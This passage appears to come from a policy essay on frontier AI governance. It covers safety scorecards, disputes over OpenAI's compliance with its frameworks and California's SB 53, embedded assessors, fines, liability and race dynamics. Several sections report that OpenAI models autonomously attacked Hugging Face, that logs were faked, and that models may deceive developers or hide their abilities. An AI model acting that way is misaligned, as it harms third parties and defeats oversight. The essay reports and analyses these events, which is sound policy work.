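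High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when their other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

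At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their federal testing agreements. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed their own, which would probably raise the count to four. SB 53 has made part of the promise to secure model weights a legal duty for some of these companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than either study and harder to interpret. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and the results of safety benchmarks. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged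 the grades.

Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future systems, where no company scored above a D+. Because the overall grade is an average, Anthropic's B+ for sharing information offsets much of its D+ for extreme risks, although a reader worried about catastrophe might care far more about the D+.

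| Company | Framework on paper, Stelling and colleagues | Public evidence of kept promises, Wang and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored | F |

The two columns of percentages use different scales, so OpenAI's 33% and 83% do not contradict each other. The institute based its frameworks section on SaferAI's indicators and used SaferAI's evidence. The two assessments are therefore not independent, which makes the similar order of companies in the three columns less reassuring.

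Some of the institute's indicators measure conduct, such as whether independent testers had real access to a model before its release and how a company responded to harmful incidents. Others measure something else, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can decline to endorse that call without breaking any promise.

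The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said this suggested that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The finding is serious, but it concerns the companies' written policies and does not show that they broke the old pledges while those were in force.

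The Index covers evidence up to early June, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The experts had ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it ran many kinds of tests and worked with outside testers. Yet OpenAI failed for days to notice that its own test had led to a break-in. This one incident doesn't prove the ranking wrong, since other companies may have tested even less.

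### Whether scorecards reward paperwork

The obvious objection to all three exercises is that a company can raise its score by rewriting its documents without changing its practices, for example by replacing "may" with "will" throughout its framework. A careful company that publishes little would also look careless. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can rate companies too high or too low. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

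The objection applies especially to Chinese developers, whose government relies less on published policies. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this bias. It still concluded that the ratings of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflected those rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

Companies' documents are still worth scoring, because nobody can check whether a company kept a promise it never wrote down. For the same reason, counting allegations would be an even worse way to rank companies than scoring their documents. Most of the accusations below concern OpenAI, partly because it published rules precise enough for people to argue over whether it broke them.

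### Reports that came late or not at all

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a safety framework by the time of the study, well after the February 2025 deadline. The six include Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies to publish one.

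Other companies published a framework but were slow to report on particular models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), even though its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. It published the card in August. The draft had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, also published in August, no longer included those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but this uncertainty is why a company should explain such changes when it makes them.

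Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. That label affected when Google thought its report was due, but the public could already use the model and was exposed to the same risk. SB 53 leaves less room for such delays because it requires companies to publish their reports by the time they release a model.

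### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company had treated as High in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but chose to act as if it did.

Within days, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. It argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The group said this also violated SB 53. If so, it would be the first known violation of the statute.

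OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the report on the model. It also said that its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

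Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's case is weakest in how it handled uncertainty. It could not establish that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed, as a precaution, that the model did. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, but there it took the less cautious course and left out the safeguards. A company may have good technical reasons for treating two dangers differently, but leaving out the safeguards was also cheaper for OpenAI.

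The legal question depends largely on who interprets an unclear framework. If courts accepted any plausible reading the company offered, companies could escape their promises by drafting them vaguely, but if courts always chose the strictest reading, companies would write as little as possible. OpenAI can at least point out that it published its interpretation alongside the model, before the complaint.

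Nobody has settled the matter publicly. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. If GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had also rated High, could work alone for days, it needed the safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation. The attack is weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it doesn't show that this model had the same autonomy five months earlier.

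Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt development under its framework. OpenAI did not say whether they had, but said it was conducting a review. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the definition of Critical refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

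### Missing risk tiers and the state's investigation

In September, the Midas Project made another accusation, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote with SB 53 in mind. Under the framework, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

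OpenAI again said that it was confident of its compliance. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and it had published assessments of the models under it. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just caused alarm, so readers could not learn from the reports how OpenAI rated it.

This allegation is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check whether a published report lists a tier. It may also be less serious, because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and managed the risk properly, failing only to disclose them. But outsiders can't rule out that it never assigned them, which would mean it ignored its own procedure.

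State investigators might be able to check what scorecard authors cannot, because they can subpoena a company's internal records. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit that followed in November could bring evidence about the company's conduct into open court, but it concerns the summer's cybersecurity incidents and may not answer the question about GPT-5.3-Codex.

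### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began to let outsiders see much more of their internal work. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

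An assessor with this kind of access could answer questions that can't be settled from published documents. In February, an assessor inside OpenAI might have been able to see which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex had and how staff had judged its autonomy. The assessor could not have decided what the framework's wording meant, but the public would have known the facts when arguing about it. There is some sign that outside scrutiny changes behaviour. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

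At OpenAI, each assessor works within a scope it has agreed with the company. If the agreement covers the monitoring of agents, for example, the assessor might have no right to examine a decision about biological risk. METR's access at Anthropic seems broader because it resembles an employee's, but Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could otherwise explain how to steal a model or get around its safeguards. Delays can do harm because customers may already be using the model. If a report appears six weeks after a new model's release, customers will have gone that long without any warnings in the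 report.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank examiner is backed by a public authority, and the bank can't send them away. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host resident assessors. A contract might make ending their access slow or embarrassing, but either company could decline to renew the contract.

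This dependence could also affect the assessors. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, but if it writes a harsh report, it might lose access that it would struggle to replace. For its latest Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. Readers of the new reports will need to know about these ties, and about anything each assessor asked to see and did not get.

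## Whether fines and lawsuits would deter a dangerous release

An assessor can reveal that a company broke a promise, but only a public authority or a court can make the company pay for it. Whether the threat of paying deters a dangerous release depends on how much the company could lose, how likely the loss is, and how much it would gain from the release.

### Who can fine a developer, and how much

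The table shows the maximum fines under the main frontier AI laws. The last column shows how long a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes to earn the amount of each fine.

| Law | Who seeks or imposes the fine | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York | Attorney General, in court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 10.5 or 31.5 minutes |
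| Illinois | Attorney General, in court | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 10.5 or 31.5 minutes |
| European Union | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

All three states scale the fine to the severity of the violation. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day if a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement, so a company that ignored the rule for a year could owe $365,000.

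The sponsors of the state laws had wanted much larger fines. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King called the stakes in the final law "modest" and reported that Governor Hochul had pressed for lower penalties. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones if a training run used $1 billion of computing power. When Illinois enacted its law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

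The EU's limit is far higher, but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company only if it finds, after giving the company a chance to respond, that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue rose from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine during the second year would be $300 million, not $1.5 billion.

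### When a fine outweighs the gain

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule, and expects a fine F with probability p. If it cares only about money, the fine deters it only if:

p × F > G

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might promise a safety test that would delay a new model by a week, then find that skipping the test would bring in an extra $100 million of profit. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain, because the gain is a hundred times larger. The EU's maximum fine for this company, $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of having to pay it were above 6.7%. If skipping the test brought in $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 67%, and if it brought in more than $1.5 billion, no EU fine would be enough.

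The state fines apply to each violation, so they could add up. AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains no rule for counting violations. If a company skipped the same test on ten models, the Attorney General could argue for ten fines, but even ten fines would total only $10 million.

The probability of a fine is also well below 100%. The Attorney General first has to learn of the violation, and a company can contest what its own framework means. Neither of the Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI has led to an announced fine. Davis Wright Tremaine also warned that the California and New York laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge, because agencies are under a presidential order to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

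The EU can impose a larger fine but may hesitate to do so. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the Act is enforced for years. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. It has proposed adding 38 staff to the AI Office, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

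Raising the state fine would make no difference when a company's own framework permits a dangerous release and its paperwork is in order, because the company would not face a state fine at all.

### Losses that the fine leaves out

A company that breaks a safety rule can lose much more than the fine. Customers may leave, employees may quit, and investors may ask for better terms. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state had already decided that the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack, so fear of a fine for failing to report it can hardly explain the request. But reputational damage depends on people finding out, and developers' incident reports to California are confidential.

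A court or regulator can also order a company to change what it does. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, and half of that comes from its newest model. If the Commission took the model off the EU market for three months, the company would lose $1.25 billion in sales, almost as much as the maximum fine. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, but California's Attorney General is also using older laws. His November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance, and in such a case a court can order the defendant to stop the harmful conduct or pay to remedy the harm. His office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

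Losing government business could also cost a company far more than a state fine. The threat of that loss may make the company more or less careful, depending on what the government wants. In February 2026, Anthropic lost federal work because it refused to loosen limits on how the government could use its models.

### Negligence and product liability

Victims cannot sue for violations of the state laws themselves. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves rights and remedies under existing law, and the California and Illinois laws have similar clauses. So people harmed by an AI system can still sue under tort law, the general law on compensation for injuries.

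The most common claim is negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. American judges sometimes assess care with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so a developer that left it out would be careless under this formula.

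Negligence law contains a general standard of safety that the state AI laws lack. A company that followed its own lenient framework could still lose in court, because the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. If the company broke its framework, victims could use that as evidence of carelessness.

Courts also generally don't compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. If AI agents shut down a port, the owner of damaged cranes could sue, but a factory that closed because its parts arrived late usually couldn't.

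Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. A victim might argue that a model's design was defective because a safer one was feasible, and could point to a rival's better safeguards. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. In Europe, a revised directive expressly treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove fault. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

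### Proving that the model caused the harm

Causation would be the hardest thing to prove in many lawsuits over AI catastrophes. Suppose a terrorist had a 10% chance of making a pathogen without AI and a 15% chance with a model's help, used the model, and succeeded. Of every 15 such successes, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the terrorist would have failed without the model is one in three. Civil courts normally require more than one in two, so the victims would lose on this evidence, even though the model raised the danger by half. The model would have to more than double the attacker's chance of success for the victims to win on the probabilities alone.

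Better evidence could change the result. The attacker's conversations with the model might show that it corrected an error that had stopped all earlier attempts. But the attacker might have used several companies' models, and each company could blame the others.

Developers would also argue that the attacker was responsible for the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, though usually not if the crime was foreseeable. Developers would find it difficult to call a biological attack unforeseeable, because their own safety frameworks discuss it. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible, but it does not create a new defence.

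Open-weight models make it harder to hold a developer liable. An attacker can run the model on a private computer, so the developer has no record of the conversations. If someone else removed the safeguards first, the developer could argue that this person substantially changed the product. The victims could reply that removing safeguards is cheap and common, so a careful developer would have expected it. The person who removed them may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, which would leave the original developer as the only defendant worth suing.

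An autonomous attack may be easier to prove. In the Hugging Face case, logs connected OpenAI's models to the break-in, and no outside criminal had directed them. But that attack did far less damage than it could have, and ordinary compensation covers only actual damage.

### Shavell's two arguments

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He saw advantages in liability because companies often know more than regulators about their own risks, and courts have to spend money only when harm occurs. But he argued that the threat of a lawsuit is too weak when the harm can exceed what the company owns or when the victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

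Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $1 billion. If the developer has only $300 billion in assets to lose, its own expected loss is $300 million. A $500 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth its cost to society, but it would cost the developer more than the expected loss it avoids.

The second problem makes this worse. If the victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning in court, the developer's expected loss would fall to $60 million, and it would have no financial reason to buy even a $100 million safeguard that would prevent $1 billion in expected harm.

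These figures overstate the legal deterrent, because much of an AI company's value lies in investors' hopes for its future. Those hopes would disappear after a disaster, so victims might collect far less than $300 billion. A smaller developer with $1 billion in assets would have an expected loss of at most $1 million for the same risk.

Executives have reasons to avoid a catastrophe apart from the threat of a lawsuit, including conscience and the fact that they might be among the victims. They may well buy the safeguard for those reasons, but the reasons are weakest when executives sincerely underestimate the danger.

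Long-term risks fit Shavell's second situation, where the injurer may never be sued, especially well. If human control erodes over twenty years, nobody may be able to name a defendant, prove a particular injury or sue before the legal deadline. If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no claimants.

### Proposals to make developers pay more

Some reformers would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims would not need to identify the precaution that the company should have taken, which is useful when only the company understands its model. They would still have to prove causation, and the company could not pay more than it owned. Critics object that a developer might withhold a valuable model because it would be liable for all the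 harm while other people enjoyed many of the benefits.

Compulsory insurance partly addresses the problem that a company may have too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. An insurer that had to pay claims could inspect a laboratory, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurers would struggle to set prices because they would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas car insurers have data on millions of accidents. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so a law would have to require much less cover and leave the largest losses uninsured. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the insurer doesn't monitor it.

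Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for the risk before a larger accident could bankrupt it or kill the people who would sue.

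In the earlier example, the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets by $700 billion. At a one-in-1,000 chance, the developer ignores $700 million of expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness has a one-in-100 chance of causing a near miss with $50 million of damage. To make the developer take the ignored harm into account, a court would have to award $70 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, since 1% of $70 billion is $700 million.

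That award would be 1,400 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and nine times the compensation here is $450 million. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, so the limit may not be absolute. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop.

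The practical objection seems even stronger, because a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the estimate changed from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the award would fall from $70 billion to $7 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The scheme also works only if a near miss comes before the catastrophe. Still, it would give developers a reason to take incidents such as the Hugging Face hack seriously, whereas ordinary damages cover only the small amount of harm that a near miss causes.

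Another approach comes from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large American reactors must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. An AI version would pay victims faster than years of litigation and would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety.

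But $16 billion is only 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss. The United States has dozens of reactors to share the cost, but only a few frontier developers. If five developers each promised $50 billion, the fund would cover a quarter of the loss. The cap also leaves taxpayers or victims to bear the rest, which weakens deterrence for the largest disasters. A foreign company that published its weights online could stay out of the fund entirely.

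### Bills to make developers pay less

Some legislators have tried to limit liability instead. For example, Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

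Under the bill, ordinary carelessness would not have been enough for a claim. Its threshold also had a strange effect, since a careless developer whose model helped to kill 99 people with a chemical weapon could still have faced a negligence suit but could have been immune if the weapon had killed 100.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), required the protocol to include only a "high-level summary" of tests, thresholds and safeguards. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by accepting the EU Code or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the agency had no power to stop a release. A developer could therefore have released a model after federal testers found a serious danger in it and still kept its immunity, unless a court judged the release reckless.

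OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a very weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

There is a reasonable case for shielding developers from some lawsuits. A developer that follows good practice may still face ruinous claims over a danger nobody understood at the time, and a shield could reward companies for publishing and following a strict policy. But SB 3444 would have granted this shield for a policy the company wrote itself, with no minimum standard. It would also have removed the negligence claim for disasters in which the threat of losing all its assets is already too weak to deter a developer.

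The bill never received a recorded committee vote. The Senate extended its deadline several times, and the bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Illinois enacted SB 315, its law on frameworks and audits, in July with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. That law contains no liability shield and expressly preserves existing remedies.

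In June 2025 US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a similar proposal, the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published specified information about their models. Congress has not passed it. An early version of California's SB 813 would also have given developers a legal defence if an approved private body had certified their models. In the version that Governor Newsom signed, an audit is only evidence for a court to weigh. This seems a better incentive than immunity, because a careful company can benefit from a good audit while victims can still show that the auditor missed something.

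## Arguments for and against relying on self-governance

State fines are small next to a frontier developer's revenue, and lawsuits over a catastrophe could easily fail, so a developer's own policy is often the main limit on what it does. Some people think governments should mostly leave it that way. Several of their reasons are worth considering, even for people who think the risks are grave.

### Company knowledge and slow laws

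A developer sees its models' training data, test results and failures long before anyone else. An official who lacks that knowledge might write a test that a model can pass without being any safer. An article in Fortune (2026) agreed that most expertise in frontier safety sits inside the companies, but argued that this should change. It argued that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the necessary skill, but that a system to require and reward independent evaluation is missing.

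The Hugging Face attack supports the article's view, because an outside evaluator found the faked logs. The people who best understand a model's dangers also may not be candid about them, and they are in the best position to play them down.

The second argument, which Adam Thierer made in a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, is that technology moves faster than legislation. He preferred "soft law", meaning guidelines and standards that people can revise without a vote, backed by existing laws against fraud and injury. California's compute threshold may be an example of legislation falling behind, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

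Leaving the details to an agency avoids fixing them in a statute, but the agency can take years to work them out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, cited a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

A company can change its own policy quickly. This helps when it has found a better test, but it also lets the company weaken a rule just as quickly, as Anthropic did shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. A statute could keep most of this flexibility by letting companies change their methods freely while requiring outside approval for any change that lowers protection.

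### Voluntary practice as a trial

A bad test might waste a few months of one company's time if it is voluntary, but could bind a whole industry for years if it is required by law. Holden Karnofsky therefore saw early safety frameworks as a way to try out practices that legislators could later require. OpenAI makes a similar case for its planned system of reporting misalignment incidents. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company-led effort could inform federal rules.

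Voluntary commitments have worked to some extent as a trial for legislation, since SB 53 requires companies to publish the kind of frameworks they were already publishing. But a company testing its own commitments can drop the most burdensome one before the test produces a result. Anthropic removed its promise to pause before it had to keep it, so legislators still don't know what a frontier company would do if such a promise became expensive. Legislators also tend to learn which safeguards companies found affordable, and these may be very different from the ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

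A better trial would have an end date and an outside record of what failed. Self-governance usually has neither.

### Protecting large companies from small ones

If a law cost every frontier developer $20 million a year in testing and paperwork, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. The large company might welcome the law solely because it burdens smaller competitors more.

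The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) objected that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list of requests, while a smaller firm would have to build a department to comply. Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models.

An exemption for small firms protects competition but, like California's revenue test, it can also exempt a company with a dangerous model. Governments could reduce this conflict by paying for some of the testing, so that small developers would spend less but still be scrutinized.

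Self-governance can entrench large companies too. If the leading laboratories write an industry standard and big customers require it, newcomers will have to follow rules that their competitors wrote. An agreement among rivals to delay their products could also break competition law, unless a statute permitted it.

### Governments that misuse their power

Perhaps the best argument for self-governance is that a government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against models it finds inconvenient. R Street raised this objection to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. States might also misuse such a power. The Next Web reported that Florida's attorney general had proposed criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state.

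A company's own rules can restrain the government, as Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were meant to do. Someone who fears that AI will help officials gather power might reasonably want companies to be able to refuse government requests.

But the US government intervened in June even though the country had no federal frontier AI statute. A new statute could limit such interventions. It would also make the power to intervene permanent, and an administration might ignore the limits until a court stopped it. The danger of abuse is therefore a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion over releases, but a much weaker one against a fixed duty to run certain tests and publish the results.

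### Why two careful companies might both rush

Competition is the most common reason for doubting that companies can govern themselves. A simple game illustrates the problem. Two companies, A and B, separately decide whether to take care or rush. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| A rushes | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

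If B takes care, A gets 7 by rushing and 5 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Even if neither is reckless or greedy, both rush and get 2 each, when they would get 5 each if both took care.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that rushes. If B takes care, A gets 4 by rushing and 5 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets −1 by rushing and 1 by taking care. Taking care is now better in both cases, so both companies take care and get 5 each. Neither pays the penalty, and both are better off than they were without it.

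The penalty has to be more than 2, which is what a company gains by rushing against a careful rival, and it has to be likely. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that rush, a penalty of 3 amounts to 1.5 on average. Rushing against a careful rival then brings 5.5, which is still more than the 5 from being careful too. To deter rushing, the regulator would have to raise the penalty above 4 or catch more than two-thirds of offenders.

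In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a richer model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

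How much a team minds losing also matters. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the team behind would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A leader that is 0.1 ahead, with an enmity of 1, therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.5.

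Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams and greater enmity between teams can both make the race more dangerous. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which suggests that transparency does not always help. A company that publishes how far ahead it is may encourage its nearest rival to cut corners on safety. Publishing its safeguards is different, because that lets rivals see whether it is being careful.

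The numbers in these models are invented, and the two-company game leaves out several factors that affect whether real companies behave this way.

### Repeated play, choosy customers and foreign rivals

Companies release models again and again, so they can punish one another. Suppose A and B each take care until the other rushes, and then rush forever. A company that always takes care gets 5 in every round. One that rushes gets 7 once and 2 in each round afterwards. If *w* is the chance that there will be another round, taking care is at least as good when:

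5/(1 − w) ≥ 7 + 2w/(1 − w)

This gives a *w* of at least 0.4, so two companies that expect to keep competing could both stay careful without any law.

However, each company must be able to see when the other rushes, and skipped safety tests are easy to hide. The companies must also expect the competition to continue. An executive who believes that the first company to automate AI research will win permanently might set *w* close to zero, and voluntary restraint would then fail just when the models were most dangerous.

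Customers could also reward care. Suppose that when one company rushes and the other doesn't, customers worth 2.5 move to the careful one. Rushing against a careful rival now brings 4.5 instead of 7, and taking care against a rushing rival brings 3.5 instead of 1. Taking care is then the better choice whether or not the rival rushes, again without a penalty. A bank that fears a data breach might well choose the more careful supplier. But most buyers can't judge a model's safety, and they have less reason to worry about a pathogen that someone else makes with it than about the price and quality of their own service.

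The hardest case is a foreign rival that the penalty does not reach. That rival will rush, because rushing gives it a higher payoff whatever the domestic company does. The domestic company, facing the penalty of 3, takes care and gets 1, while the rival gets 7. Without the penalty, both would have rushed and got 2, so the law leaves the domestic company worse off and its rival much better off. Critics had this sort of outcome in mind in September, when they objected to the companies' calls for regulation, citing innovation, competition and China (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*).

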